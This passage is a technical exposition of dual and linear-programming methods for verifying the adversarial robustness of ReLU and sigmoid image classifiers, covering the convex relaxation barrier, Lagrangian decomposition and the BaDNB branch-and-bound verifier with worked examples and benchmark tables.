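The main experiments compared the verified error from the dual with the error an attack caused. The time limit was 300 seconds for each pair of an image and a rival class. Dvijotham and colleagues proved that for ReLU networks their dual is equivalent to the dual of Ehlers's linear program, so they focused on sigmoid and tanh networks, which that program does not cover.

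The baseline was a semidefinite programming method for networks with one hidden layer, published earlier that year by Raghunathan and colleagues. On MNIST, the dual's verified error nearly matched the attack's error for pixel changes of up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. The semidefinite method gave a useful bound only for the smallest network, which had 20 hidden neurons.

These changes are small compared with the ε = 0.1 that Wong and Kolter used on MNIST, which corresponds to about 26 units. Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledged that methods that train a network to suit the bound they use certify larger changes. The method of Dvijotham and colleagues could be applied to networks trained by any procedure. They applied it to a CIFAR-10 classifier with two hidden layers of 200 ReLUs, trained on adversarial examples, and obtained what they believed to be the first non-trivial certificates for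 that dataset, though they described the classifier itself as rather poor.

Two further tests used more complicated properties. In one, a network repeatedly predicted whether a software project on GitHub would receive more than 40 commits within 250 days, while an attacker could change its input features by up to 3% at each time step. The dual determined which predictions the attacker could cause on each day, and dynamic programming combined these into a limit on how often the prediction could switch. Early predictions were easy to change because the network still had little information. In the other test, an attacker divided a perturbation budget between two digit images to push the sum of the predicted digits as far as possible from the true sum. The dual's limit on this error was close to the error the attack achieved.

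### Training with predicted multipliers

Running hundreds of subgradient steps for every training image would be too slow. In *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018) trained a second network to predict the multipliers from the classifier's activations and the true label. They trained the two networks together, the classifier to classify well and be easy to verify, and the second network to give tight bounds. A poor prediction makes the bound looser but never invalid, so the predictor can be approximate. Predicting Wong and Kolter's original multipliers would be harder, because those must satisfy equations exactly.

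With ε = 0.1 on MNIST, the method reached a verified error of 4.44%, compared with 5.82% for Wong and Kolter. It matched their result after six minutes of training, while theirs took five hours on a slightly slower graphics processor. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the verified error at ε = 0.01 fell from 40.67% to 37.56%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03, the verified error was 73.33%, and the network misclassified 51.36% of the unchanged images.

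Little of this came from the multipliers. *A Dual Approach to Verify and Train Deep Networks* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) compared predicted multipliers with multipliers fixed at zero, which is the same as training on interval bounds. Predicting the multipliers lowered the verified error from 5.00% to 4.44% on MNIST, from 45.92% to 41.52% on SVHN and from 72.21% to 70.79% on CIFAR-10. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues called the gap surprisingly small. Their earlier, more careful training on interval bounds had done better on MNIST, and they considered it an open question whether training needed tighter bounds at all.

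### Could this dual beat every relaxation?

Tightness matters more in verification, and there was reason to expect a tighter bound from this dual than from Wong and Kolter's. A bound from the dual of a relaxed problem can't exceed the relaxation's optimum, whatever the multipliers. Dvijotham and colleagues applied multipliers to the exact problem without relaxing it first, so by weak duality their bound is limited only by the true minimum. Salman and colleagues wrote that the best bound from this dual "would seem to be strictly better" than the best from the dual of a relaxation.

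The bound still falls short of the true minimum when no single input minimises every term. In the running example, the true minimum is at x = 0.5, where the pre-activations are 0.5, 0 and -0.5. With μ = (-1, -3/4, 1/2), the four terms there are 0, 0, -0.25 and 0.75, which add up to 0.5. The dual gives only 0.25 because it minimises the third neuron's term separately. That term reaches its minimum of -0.5 at z3 = -1 or z3 = 1, but x = 0.5 gives z3 = -0.5.

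Other multipliers would change all four terms. The equivalence with Ehlers's linear program gives reason to doubt that they would improve the bound in a ReLU network, and a theorem that Salman and colleagues proved in 2019 settles the question for a much wider class of nonlinearities. In the running example, the question is whether any multipliers can raise the bound from 0.25 to 0.5.

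## 2019: the proof that both approaches share one limit

In the running example, no multipliers can raise the bound above 0.25. This follows from a general result that Salman and colleagues proved in 2019. For a ReLU network with given intermediate bounds, the best bound from the dual of the exact problem equals the single-neuron LP bound, and no choice of slopes lets bound propagation exceed that bound. They called this shared limit a convex relaxation barrier and used more than 22 CPU-years to measure its gap from the true answer.

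### The linear program of the running example

The single-neuron LP lets each output lie anywhere in its triangle. The relaxed margin y1 + y2 - y3 is smallest when y1 and y2 are as low as their triangles allow and y3 is as high as its triangle allows. For a given input x, this means y1 = max(0, x), y2 = max(0, 1 - 2x) and y3 = (1 - x)/2, which is the upper line at z3 = -x. The relaxed margin is then

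- 1/2 - (3/2)x for x between -1 and 0
- 1/2 - (1/2)x for x between 0 and 0.5
- (3/2)x - 1/2 for x between 0.5 and 1

It falls until x = 0.5 and rises afterwards, so the LP optimum is 0.25. The true margin at x = 0.5 is 0.5. The difference comes from the third neuron, whose pre-activation there is -0.5. The ReLU outputs 0, but the triangle allows 0.25.

The triangle point (-0.5, 0.25) also shows why multipliers on the exact equations do no better. It is a weighted average of two points on the ReLU's graph, (-1, 0) with weight 3/4 and (1, 1) with weight 1/4. Two settings of the variables share x = 0.5, z1 = 0.5 and z2 = 0, but one has z3 = -1 and the other has z3 = 1. In both, every output is the true ReLU of its pre-activation. Each setting violates only the equation z3 = -x, by -0.5 in the first and 1.5 in the second. With weights 3/4 and 1/4, these violations average to zero.

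The multiplier terms therefore cancel in the weighted average of the two Lagrangians, whatever the multipliers are. This leaves the weighted average of the margins 0.5 and -0.5, which is 0.25. The dual function is the minimum of the Lagrangian, so it cannot exceed the Lagrangian's value at either setting or the weighted average of the two values.

### The two theorems

Salman and colleagues stated their result for a broad class of relaxations. A layer-wise relaxation replaces each equation y = σ(z) with two inequalities, which keep y between a convex function that lies below σ on the interval [l, u] and a concave function that lies above it. The tightest choice is the greatest such convex function and the smallest such concave function. The region between them is the convex hull of the graph of σ, the smallest convex set that contains the graph. For the ReLU, this region is the triangle.

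Their Theorem 4.1, which covers only the relaxed problem, shows that the best multipliers for a layer-wise relaxation give exactly the relaxation's optimum, a property known as strong duality. The theorem requires both bounding functions to have a finite Lipschitz constant on [l, u], which means that their steepness is limited. For ReLU networks with polytope input regions, ordinary linear programming duality already guarantees strong duality, but relaxations with curved sides need a separate proof.

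The standard way to prove strong duality is to use Slater's condition, which requires a point that satisfies every inequality strictly. Some networks have no such point. For example, a neuron with zero weights and a bias of -1 always has a pre-activation of -1. If its intermediate bounds are -1 and 1, it is always at the left corner of its triangle, where the upper and lower limits on the output meet. Splitting a neuron during branch and bound can cause the same problem by forcing earlier neurons onto the edges of their regions.

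Salman and colleagues avoided the condition by shifting all the constraints slightly and showing that the optimum then falls by at most a constant times the size of the shift. If the optimum could fall arbitrarily steeply, every finite multiplier might be too small to offset the gain from violating a constraint. Because the fall is limited, finite multipliers exist that attain the relaxed optimum.

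Theorem 4.2 shows that the best multipliers for the exact problem give the same bound as the best multipliers for the tightest layer-wise relaxation, provided that no two outputs of a nonlinear layer depend on the same pre-activation. Salman and colleagues call such layers non-interactive. Any function that acts on each neuron separately meets this condition, including the ReLU, sigmoid, hyperbolic tangent and step function, and so does max-pooling with non-overlapping windows.

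The proof rests on the way the dual function splits into separate terms:

1. Fix any multipliers. The nonlinearity of a neuron enters the exact problem's dual function only through the minimum of μz - λσ(z) over z in [l, u].
2. This is the minimum of the linear function μz - λy over the points (z, y) on the graph of σ.
3. Every point of the convex hull is a weighted average of points on the graph. The value of a linear function at such an average is the same weighted average of its values at those points, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them. The minimum over the hull therefore equals the minimum over the graph.
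4. Replacing every graph by its convex hull thus leaves the dual function unchanged at these multipliers, and the result is a dual function of the relaxed problem.
5. The two dual functions agree at all multipliers, so their maximums agree. By Theorem 4.1, that maximum is the optimum of the relaxed problem.

Step 4 omits a difference between the two problems' multipliers. The relaxed problem has two inequalities for each neuron, each with its own non-negative multiplier, while the exact problem has a single multiplier λ of either sign. Salman and colleagues showed that raising both non-negative multipliers by the same amount can only lower the bound, so only their difference is useful. The sign of λ then selects the side of the hull, lower if negative and upper if positive, just as the sign of a coefficient selects a line in bound propagation.

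For an unstable ReLU, the 2018 verifier compared the values of μz - λrelu(z) at z = l, 0 and u. On the ReLU's graph, these three points are the corners of the triangle relaxation, and a linear function over a triangle always attains its minimum at a corner. The algorithm was therefore already minimising over the relaxation, although its equations contained the exact ReLU.

The equivalence is useful in practice for smooth nonlinearities. The upper side of a sigmoid's convex hull is sometimes a straight segment from the left end of the curve to a point of tangency, followed by the curve itself. De Palma and colleagues find that point numerically. The exact problem's dual gives the same best bound using only the sigmoid and its derivative, without constructing the hull. Salman and colleagues recommend solving this dual when the relaxation is not piecewise linear. For ReLU networks, they used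 standard LP solvers.

### When a Lagrangian bound can beat a linear program

Researchers in integer programming had faced the same question decades earlier. An integer program minimises a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Its LP relaxation drops only the whole-number restriction. A Lagrangian relaxation keeps that restriction but replaces some of the linear constraints with penalty terms in the objective, so that the remaining problem is easy to solve.

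Arthur Geoffrion published a paper in 1974 that gave a criterion for when the Lagrangian bound can be better. In *Lagrangian Relaxation for Integer Programming*, Geoffrion (2010) credits several people with helping him start that paper. In *The Lagrangian Relaxation Method for Solving Integer Programming Problems*, Fisher (2004) credits the 1974 paper with the method's name.

The criterion follows from another way of writing the Lagrangian dual. Fisher shows that the best Lagrangian bound is the optimum of a linear program over weighted averages of the subproblem's feasible points, where the constraints moved into the objective only have to hold on average. Averaging the two settings in the running example gives one such point. The LP relaxation also allows these averages, because they satisfy all its constraints. It may allow other points, so the best Lagrangian bound is always at least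 as good as the LP bound.

Geoffrion's criterion is the integrality property. A subproblem has this property if allowing fractional values never changes its optimum, whatever the multipliers. The best Lagrangian bound then equals the LP bound. If the subproblem lacks the property, the Lagrangian bound may be tighter, but is not always.

Fisher's main example shows both possibilities. The task is to assign each job to exactly one machine at the lowest total cost, without exceeding any machine's capacity. If the multipliers move the capacity limits into the objective, each job can be assigned separately to the machine with the lowest adjusted cost. Splitting a job between machines could not lower this cost, so the integrality property holds and the bound is no better than the LP's. If the multipliers instead move the requirement that every job goes to exactly one machine into the objective,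 the subproblem for each machine is to select a set of jobs that fits its capacity. Allowing fractions of jobs can lower the adjusted cost here, because they fill leftover capacity, so the Lagrangian bound can be better than the LP's, but the subproblems are harder to solve.

In the dual of the exact verification problem, each unstable ReLU is a separate subproblem. The mixed-integer formulation uses a variable δ to mark the ReLU as off (0) or on (1). If δ may take fractional values, the formulation's four inequalities describe a region whose corners, written as (z, y, δ), are (l, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (u, u, 1). Every corner has a whole-number δ, and a linear function attains its minimum at a corner, so the subproblem has the integrality property. Geoffrion's criterion then gives the ReLU case of Theorem 4.2. A better Lagrangian bound needs subproblems that include more of the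 network, such as several neurons with their shared inputs, and these are harder to solve.

### From propagated lines to multipliers

The theorem identifies the best dual bound, but a verifier that uses bound propagation never solves for the best multipliers. Salman and colleagues wrote the backward pass that converts propagated lines into multipliers as a recursion. Let sₖ be the slopes of the lower lines in layer k and rₖ the slopes of the upper lines. Write [λ]₊ for max(λ, 0) and [λ]₋ for min(λ, 0), entry by entry. Then

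λₘ = -c,

μₖ = rₖ[λₖ]₊ + sₖ[λₖ]₋, also entry by entry,

λₖ₋₁ = Wₖᵀμₖ.

This is the 2018 backward pass with the signs reversed, because λₖ is minus the coefficient on a layer's outputs and μₖ is minus the coefficient on its pre-activations. If the lower lines pass through the origin, the bound is min_{x∈X}(−μ₁ᵀW₁x) + c₀ − Σₖ(μₖᵀbₖ + tₖᵀ[λₖ]₊), where the sum is over all layers and tₖ contains the intercepts of the upper lines.

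In the running example, lower slopes of 1 and 3/4 give the multipliers (-1, -3/4, 1/2). These multipliers give a bound of 0.25, which is the LP optimum. One backward pass can therefore reach the optimum if it uses the right slopes.

Salman and colleagues derived the recursion for the dual of the relaxation that has one lower and one upper line per neuron. De Palma and colleagues proved (Proposition 3) that for ReLU networks the same multipliers also work in the dual of the exact problem, as CROWN's did in the running example. For each neuron, the proof compares the constant in the propagated bound with the smallest of μl, 0 and (μ - λ)u, which are the values of μz - λrelu(z) at z = l, 0 and u.

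If λ is negative or zero, the recursion sets μ = sλ, with s between 0 and 1. Both μl and (μ - λ)u are at least zero, so the minimum is 0. Bound propagation also adds no constant, because the lower line passes through the origin. If λ is positive, the recursion sets μ = λu/(u - l). The values at l and u both equal λul/(u - l), which is negative and therefore the minimum. The upper line's intercept contributes the same amount to the propagated bound. Stable neurons contribute zero in both computations, so the two bounds agree term by term.

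A propagated bound can fall below the LP optimum because the verifier fixes one lower line for each neuron in advance, while the triangle has two lower sides. It can also fall below the optimum of the looser two-line relaxation. De Palma and colleagues write that relaxation as a program that keeps every output between its two lines and every pre-activation between its intermediate bounds. Bound propagation uses the intermediate bounds to draw the lines but does not enforce them on the hidden neurons.

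A forward pass can confirm that this omission did not loosen the bound. It starts from the input that minimises the propagated function and computes the layers in order, placing each output on the line that the backward pass used for it. If all the pre-activations stay within their intermediate bounds, the resulting point is feasible in the two-line program and its relaxed margin equals the propagated bound, so the backward pass has solved the program exactly. This always happens in a network with one hidden layer if its intermediate bounds are the interval limits over the input region. It also happens in deeper networks if the verifier computed all the intermediate bounds by the same kind of backward pass with the same lines.

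Propagation can give a looser bound than the two-line program when the intermediate bounds are tighter than those it would compute itself, for example after a split. Suppose a verifier splits the third neuron of the running example and considers the case z3 ≥ 0, where y3 = z3 = -x. With a lower slope of 0 for the first neuron and 1 for the second, the propagated function is (1 - 2x) + x = 1 - x. Its minimum over the whole input range is 0, at x = 1, but z3 = -1 there, which violates z3 ≥ 0. The two-line program enforces z3 ≥ 0, and hence x ≤ 0, so its optimum is 1.

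The multipliers can use the limit that propagation does not use. The recursion gives μ3 = 1 for the third neuron. Raising μ3 to 2 cancels the coefficient on x, while the neuron's own term, now z3 over [0, 1], still has a minimum of 0, so the bound rises from 0 to 1. Lower-bound slopes of 1 for both remaining neurons would also have given a bound of 1 in this example, so the extra freedom in the multipliers compensated for a poor choice of slopes.

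### Solving every linear program

The theorems place the bounds in order without showing how large the differences are on trained networks. Perhaps the fast methods of 2018 were loose mainly because they chose slopes by fixed rules, and an exact LP solution would certify nearly everything that was true. Salman and colleagues tested this by comparing three methods:

- LP-GREEDY uses Wong and Kolter's fixed multipliers for both the intermediate bounds and the final margin.
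- LP-LAST keeps these intermediate bounds but solves the final linear program exactly.
- LP-ALL also computes the intermediate bounds by solving linear programs, from the first layer to the last, and therefore gives the tightest bounds of the three.

LP-ALL was far too slow for ordinary use. Salman and colleagues estimated that it would have to solve roughly 100,000 linear programs to check ten images on a network with 10,000 neurons. At 10 seconds each, these would take a single processor about 11 days. The whole study involved around 100 million programs, which they spread over a cluster of 1,000 machines.

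One experiment measured verified error on MNIST for small fully connected networks with either one hidden layer of 500 neurons or two of 100. The networks were trained normally, adversarially on examples from projected gradient descent, or with Wong and Kolter's method, which trains on the propagated bound. The experiment also used a mixed-integer solver, limited to one hour per problem, and a projected gradient attack, which gave a lower bound on the true error under attack.

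The table gives results for the network with two hidden layers. The last three columns are upper limits on the true error.

| Training | ε | Error from attack | Mixed-integer solver | LP-ALL | LP-GREEDY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 4.17% | 5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
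| On the propagated bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| On the propagated bound | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

For the adversarially trained network at ε = 0.1, solving all the linear programs (LP-ALL) lowered the verified error by about 10 percentage points. It still left 61.59% of the images without a certificate, while the mixed-integer solver left 34.37%. At least 27% of the test images were therefore robust even though LP-ALL could not certify them. The true share may be larger, because the mixed-integer solver ran out of time on some images.

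The result was different for the networks trained on the propagated bound, where the mixed-integer solver finished on every image and so gave the exact errors. At ε = 0.3, LP-ALL came within 0.32 percentage points of the exact error and removed almost all of LP-GREEDY's excess over it, so the looseness came mostly from the choice of multipliers and very little from the triangle relaxation. But this network was of limited use because it misclassified 39.22% of the unchanged images. At ε = 0.1, where the network misclassified 4.09% of the unchanged images, LP-ALL removed only about a quarter of the excess.

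A second experiment covered larger networks, including convolutional ones and fully connected ones with nine hidden layers. Salman and colleagues searched for the largest ε each method could certify and compared it with the smallest ε at which the attack succeeded. On MNIST, the attack's ε was 1.5 to 5 times the certified ε for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times for networks trained on the propagated bound. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times the certified ε for all the networks. Neither LP-LAST nor LP-ALL closed much of the gap.

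This second comparison is weaker evidence about the relaxation, because a better attack might have succeeded at a smaller distance and the search covered only ten images from each dataset. The mixed-integer results are more informative because they prove that many images without an LP certificate were robust. Although these results come from small networks, they are enough to show that better multipliers alone would not make the bounds tight.

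### What the barrier covers

The barrier applies to Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN, DeepPoly and interval bound propagation, and to the dual methods of 2018. They use different bounding lines and multipliers, but none can give a lower bound above the optimum of the tightest layer-wise relaxation with the same intermediate bounds. Their bounds can be far below this optimum. In the running example, the fixed slope rules gave lower bounds between -1 and 0, while the limit was 0.25.

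Both sides of the comparison must use the same intermediate bounds, because a propagated bound can beat an LP bound that starts from worse ones. Suppose the linear program used the bounds [-1, 3] for z3 instead of [-1, 1]. The third neuron's upper line would become (3/4)(z3 + 1), and the optimum of the linear program would fall from 0.25 to 0.125. Bound propagation with the original bounds and slopes of 1 and 3/4 would still give 0.25.

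LP-ALL avoids this problem by solving linear programs for the intermediate bounds too, but these programs use the same triangle relaxation. Any looseness in an early layer widens the triangles in later layers, and Salman and colleagues expected this to matter most in very deep or recurrent networks. A verifier that finds tighter intermediate bounds another way can therefore do better than LP-ALL. In the running example, the intermediate bounds are already exact, so the remaining gap of 0.25 must come from relaxing each ReLU separately.

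Branch and bound can close that gap, because a split replaces a triangle with a straight line. In the running example, if z3 ≤ 0, the third output is zero, x is at least 0, and the linear program gives 0.5. If z3 ≥ 0, it gives 1. The smaller value, 0.5, is the true minimum, so a single split is enough. Salman and colleagues excluded such hybrid methods from their framework, along with exact verifiers and methods that bound how quickly the network's output can change.

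The framework also excludes convex relaxations that treat neurons jointly, such as linear constraints on several neurons and semidefinite relaxations. These can be tighter, but Salman and colleagues note that the layer-wise relaxation can give a better bound than a semidefinite one, for instance when a layer has only one neuron.

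## 2020 to 2021: optimising the dual inside branch and bound

Since no choice of multipliers can give a tighter bound than the single-neuron LP, later work on the dual tried to approach the LP bound faster. In 2020 Bunel and colleagues introduced a dual with about half as many multipliers, and in 2021 De Palma and colleagues built a complete verifier around it. Their experiments tested whether a tighter bound is worth the extra computation when a verifier must compute a bound for each of many thousands of subproblems.

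### Copying variables between layers

The new dual uses Lagrangian decomposition, a technique from a 1987 paper by Monique Guignard and Siwhan Kim. It splits a problem into subproblems, gives each subproblem its own copy of any variable it shares with another, and penalises only differences between the copies.

Bunel and colleagues cut the network at the pre-activations. Each zₖ becomes two variables: zₖᴬ, which the linear map of layer k produces, and zₖᴮ, which the ReLUs of layer k receive. One piece contains the input region and the first linear map. Every other piece contains a layer of ReLUs, with each unstable one relaxed to its triangle, and the linear map that follows. Only the equations zₖᴮ = zₖᴬ get multipliers, so the Lagrangian is

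cᵀyₘ + c₀ + Σₖ μₖᵀ(zₖᴮ - zₖᴬ).

Replacing zₖᴬ by Wₖyₖ₋₁ + bₖ splits the minimum into small problems that need no solver:

- For the input, minimise -μ₁ᵀW₁x over X.
- For each hidden neuron, minimise μz - ay over the points (z, y) of its triangle. Here a is the neuron's entry of Wₖ₊₁ᵀμₖ₊₁, or of -c in the last hidden layer.

For an unstable neuron, the minimum occurs at a corner of the triangle, as in the 2018 dual, so it is the smallest of μl, 0 and (μ - a)u. The dual function q(μ) is the sum of all these minimums and the constants c₀ - Σₖ μₖᵀbₖ.

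### Why the new bound is never worse

The 2018 dual treated a neuron's pre-activation and its output as separate variables and linked them with a second multiplier, λ. The running example shows how much a bad λ can loosen the bound. The table gives the minimums for μ = (-1, -3/4, 1/2).

| Dual | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Input | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 dual with λ = 0 | -1 | -2.25 | -1.5 | 0.75 | -4 |
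| Lagrangian decomposition | 0 | 0 | -0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

For the first neuron, both duals minimise y1 - z1. With λ = 0, the 2018 dual can combine an output of 0 with a pre-activation of 1, which gives -1. The triangle requires y1 ≥ z1, so the decomposition gives 0.

Theorem 2 of De Palma and colleagues generalises this to every ReLU network: q(μ) ≥ d(μ, λ) for every λ, where d(μ, λ) is the 2018 bound. In the proof, μz - ay has its minimum at a corner of the triangle, where y = relu(z). At such a point, the expression equals μz - λrelu(z) plus (λ - a)y. The 2018 dual minimises these two parts separately, and the sum of their minimums can't exceed the minimum of their sum.

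When λ = a for every neuron, (λ - a)y is zero and the two bounds are equal. The decomposition is therefore the 2018 dual restricted to λₘ = -c and λₖ₋₁ = Wₖᵀμₖ. Multipliers converted from a propagated bound already satisfy these equations, so the search can start from CROWN's bound here too. Salman and colleagues wrote down this restricted dual in 2019 but did not study whether it helps an iterative solver.

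The running example exaggerates the practical difference. Dvijotham and colleagues already set λₘ = -c, which makes the two duals identical in a network with one hidden layer. In deeper networks, their solver still has to find λ for all the earlier layers, and the bound is looser until λ and μ match.

Both duals have the same best bound, the single-neuron LP bound, so the new dual's only possible advantage is speed. Guignard and Kim had shown that decomposition can give a better optimum than ordinary Lagrangian relaxation, but it doesn't here because each piece still separates into single neurons, and these subproblems still have Geoffrion's integrality property.

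### Two solvers

The simpler solver is a supergradient method, which is the 2018 subgradient method under the name usual for a concave function. Each step has three parts:

1. Find the input x that minimises the input term, and compute z₁ᴬ = W₁x + b₁.
2. For every hidden neuron, pick the corner with the smallest value. This gives zₖᴮ and yₖ, and the next linear map turns yₖ into zₖ₊₁ᴬ.
3. Change each μₖ in proportion to zₖᴮ - zₖᴬ.

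The operations that take the most computation are all multiplications by Wₖ or its transpose, as they are when evaluating a network and computing its gradients. Standard deep-learning software can therefore run them on a graphics processor (GPU) and handle convolutional layers efficiently.

Like the 2018 steps, supergradient steps can overshoot. The second solver, which De Palma and colleagues call proximal, penalises moving the multipliers far from their current values. This amounts to adding the quadratic term Σₖ ‖zₖᴮ - zₖᴬ‖²/(2ηₖ) to the Lagrangian. A larger weight ηₖ makes the changes to μₖ smaller.

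The quadratic term connects the pieces, so comparing corners no longer gives the exact minimum. The solver approximates the minimum with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm. At each step, it minimises a linear approximation of the objective at the current point by comparing corners, then moves part of the way towards the result. Minimising a one-variable quadratic gives the best step length, which therefore needs no tuning. The solver updates the layers in turn, so that each layer can use its neighbours' latest values. After a set number of passes through the layers (two in De Palma and colleagues' experiments), it adds (zₖᴮ - zₖᴬ)/ηₖ to μₖ.

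An approximate minimum of the quadratic objective is not a valid bound. The solver therefore evaluates q exactly at the multipliers it ends with.

### Tightness at a thousand times the cost

De Palma and colleagues first compared the methods without branching. They trained a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 on adversarial examples with ε = 8/255, then computed bounds allowing each pixel to change by up to 12/255. For each test image, they bounded the difference between the true class's score and each of the other nine classes' scores. They measured how far each bound was from the LP optimum, which they computed with the commercial solver Gurobi.

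CROWN's bounds were much tighter on average than those from Wong and Kolter's fixed slopes and took about as little time to compute. The dual solvers started from CROWN's multipliers and took roughly 1,000 times as long. A few iterations removed the loosest of CROWN's bounds, and longer runs improved the average considerably. Gurobi gave the tightest bounds but was extremely slow. Stopping it early made its bounds much worse and saved little time, because each of its iterations takes a long time.

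In the comparison between the duals, each solver ran for the same average time. A step on the decomposition takes longer than one on the 2018 dual, and a proximal step takes longer still. In the 2020 version of the test, Bunel and colleagues therefore compared 1,040 steps on the 2018 dual with 740 supergradient steps or 400 proximal steps. The supergradient solver still gave consistently better bounds than the 2018 dual, and the proximal solver's bounds were even better on average. De Palma and colleagues also evaluated q at the μ that the 2018 solver had found. This improved the bounds, as Theorem 2 predicts, but less than searching the new dual from the start.

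The difference was larger on a network with ordinary training, tested at 5/255. For some of its properties, the 2018 dual still gave loose bounds after 1,040 steps.

### The same solvers inside branch and bound

A tighter bound that takes a thousand times as long to compute would be hard to justify if branch and bound could use that time to examine a thousand times as many subproblems with a looser bound. De Palma and colleagues tested this trade-off by changing only the bounding method in BaBSR, the branch-and-bound verifier that Bunel, Lu and colleagues developed in 2019.

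The test set, OVAL, contains 100 properties for each of three CIFAR-10 networks trained to be robust with Wong and Kolter's method. The Base network has 3,172 neurons, the Wide network 6,244 and the Deep network 6,756. Each property has its own ε, chosen by binary search so that the property is neither trivial nor too hard for BaBSR. The time limit was one hour per property.

| Bounding method | Timeouts, Base | Timeouts, Wide | Timeouts, Deep | Average subproblems, Base |
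|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass propagation, fixed slopes | 66% | 84% | 53% | 725,628 |
| 2018 dual | 20% | 13% | 4% | 135,686 |
| Decomposition, supergradient | 19% | 12% | 3% | 147,347 |
| Decomposition, proximal | 20% | 10% | 3% | 166,478 |
| Gurobi | 25% | 17% | 7% | 7,014 |

Propagation examined the most subproblems but proved the fewest properties. Its speed advantage was also much smaller than in the test without branching. On the Base network, dividing the average number of subproblems by the average running time gives about 300 per second for propagation, 206 for the proximal solver and 5 for Gurobi. The proximal solver ran for only 100 iterations in this test. BaBSR also recomputes intermediate bounds after each split, which can mean thousands of bounds per subproblem, whichever method computes the final one. This shared work probably hid much of the difference in speed between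 the methods.

The three dual solvers had similar results, so most of the gain came from optimising a dual on a GPU. Switching from the 2018 dual to the decomposition added a few percentage points at most.

The dual solvers also benefit from warm starts. Each subproblem fixes the sign of one more neuron than its parent, and any multipliers give a valid bound for both. The split only removes points from the sets over which the dual minimises, so the parent's multipliers give the child a bound at least as high as the parent's. The solver can then use all its iterations to improve that bound.

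Suppose we want to prove that the margin in the running example exceeds 0.4. The multipliers (-1, -3/4, 1/2) give a lower bound of only 0.25, so the verifier splits the third neuron. Both cases inherit the bound of 0.25. In the case z3 ≤ 0, changing the multipliers to (-1, -1/2, 0) raises the bound to 0.5. In the case z3 ≥ 0, changing them to (-1, -1, 1) raises it to 1, which completes the proof.

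The propagation baseline has no multipliers to inherit. It computes one bound with CROWN's slopes and one with Wong and Kolter's, and keeps the higher. In the case z3 ≤ 0, these bounds are 0 and -0.25, so the verifier would have to split again. Lower slopes of 1 and 1/2 for the first two neurons would have given a bound of 0.5 in a single pass, but neither rule produces them. The timeouts in the top row of the table are therefore evidence against fixed slopes, but little evidence against propagation with optimised slopes, which later outperformed these dual solvers.

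The comparison with Gurobi depends partly on hardware. The dual solvers ran on one GPU and processed 300 subproblems at once on the Base network and 200 on the others, while Gurobi ran on six CPU cores. In the 2020 experiments, Bunel and colleagues gave Gurobi a single core and one subproblem at a time. Gurobi timed out on 51% of the properties of the Wide network and 54% of those of the Deep network, compared with 18% and 7% for the proximal solver. The two studies used different selections of properties, but the gap was much smaller in 2021, which suggests that parallel computation accounted for a large part of the 2020 gap.

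### Choosing the neuron to split

Multipliers can also help a verifier choose its next split. Ideally, it would try every unstable neuron, bound both cases, and keep the best split. This is called strong branching, and it is too expensive with thousands of neurons. BaBSR estimates the result for all the neurons from one backward pass with Wong and Kolter's slopes. The pass gives each neuron a multiplier λ, and the neuron's score is

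|max(0, λb) - rλb - t·max(λ, 0)|,

where b is the neuron's constant in the linear map, r = u/(u - l) is the slope of its upper line and t = -ul/(u - l) is the intercept. The last two terms are what the unstable neuron itself contributes to the propagated bound. The maximum stands for the two cases after a split. The score ignores the effect of the split on earlier layers, so it costs almost nothing to compute.

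If all the scores are low, BaBSR uses t·max(λ, 0) instead. This is the largest error of the triangle's upper side times the multiplier on that side, so it is high when a neuron's relaxation is loose and matters to the bound.

De Palma and colleagues replaced the maximum in the score with a minimum to favour splits that improve the bound in both cases. In the running example, λ = (-1, -1, 1) and b = (0, 1, 0). BaBSR's scores are 0, 0.75 and 0.5, so it splits the second neuron, which leaves the LP bound at 0.25 in both cases. The modified scores are 0, 0.25 and 0.5, so the modified rule splits the third neuron, which raises the bound to 0.5 in one case and 1 in the other.

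The full method, filtered smart branching (FSB), uses quickly computed scores only to shortlist neurons. It takes at most two from each layer, one with the highest modified score and one with the highest backup score. It then bounds both cases of each candidate split by propagation and chooses the split whose worse case has the highest bound. Propagation is precise enough for choosing a split, even though its bounds were too loose to finish the proofs in the earlier test.

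With the proximal solver computing the final bounds, FSB reduced the average number of subproblems on the Deep network from 15,443 to 1,702 and the average time from 234 to 32 seconds. Timeouts on the Base network fell from 20% to 12%. FSB needed no training and did at least as well as a graph neural network that Jingyue Lu and M. Pawan Kumar had designed to imitate strong branching. The modified score without the shortlist was less reliable. On the Deep network it tended to produce splits in early layers, so BaBSR had to recompute more intermediate bounds and verification was slower.

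### BaDNB

De Palma and colleagues combined the proximal solver and FSB in a verifier called Branch and Dual Network Bound (BaDNB). Unlike BaBSR, BaDNB computes intermediate bounds only once, before any split, using the better of CROWN and Wong and Kolter's method for each layer. On the Wide network, updating these bounds after every split reduced the average number of subproblems from 43,953 to 15,750. But verification was slightly faster without the updates, at 230 seconds instead of 248, because each subproblem took much less time.

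BaDNB also adjusts how long it optimises the multipliers. Splits deep in the search tree tend to improve the bound less than early ones, so extra iterations eventually improve it more than extra splits would in the same time. The verifier tracks the average improvement from recent splits and switches to more iterations when the estimated gain for the same time is larger. On the Wide network, this reduced the average time from 230 to 166 seconds.

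The complete system, BaDNB, timed out on 7%, 4% and 0% of the OVAL properties for the Base, Wide and Deep networks. ERAN, a toolbox that combines propagation with linear and mixed-integer programming, timed out on 5%, 9% and 0%. On the Deep network, BaDNB took 10.5 seconds on average and ERAN took 546, hence the claimed speed-up of "up to 50". However, the ERAN results came from a 2020 competition, where it ran on 14 processor cores without a GPU.

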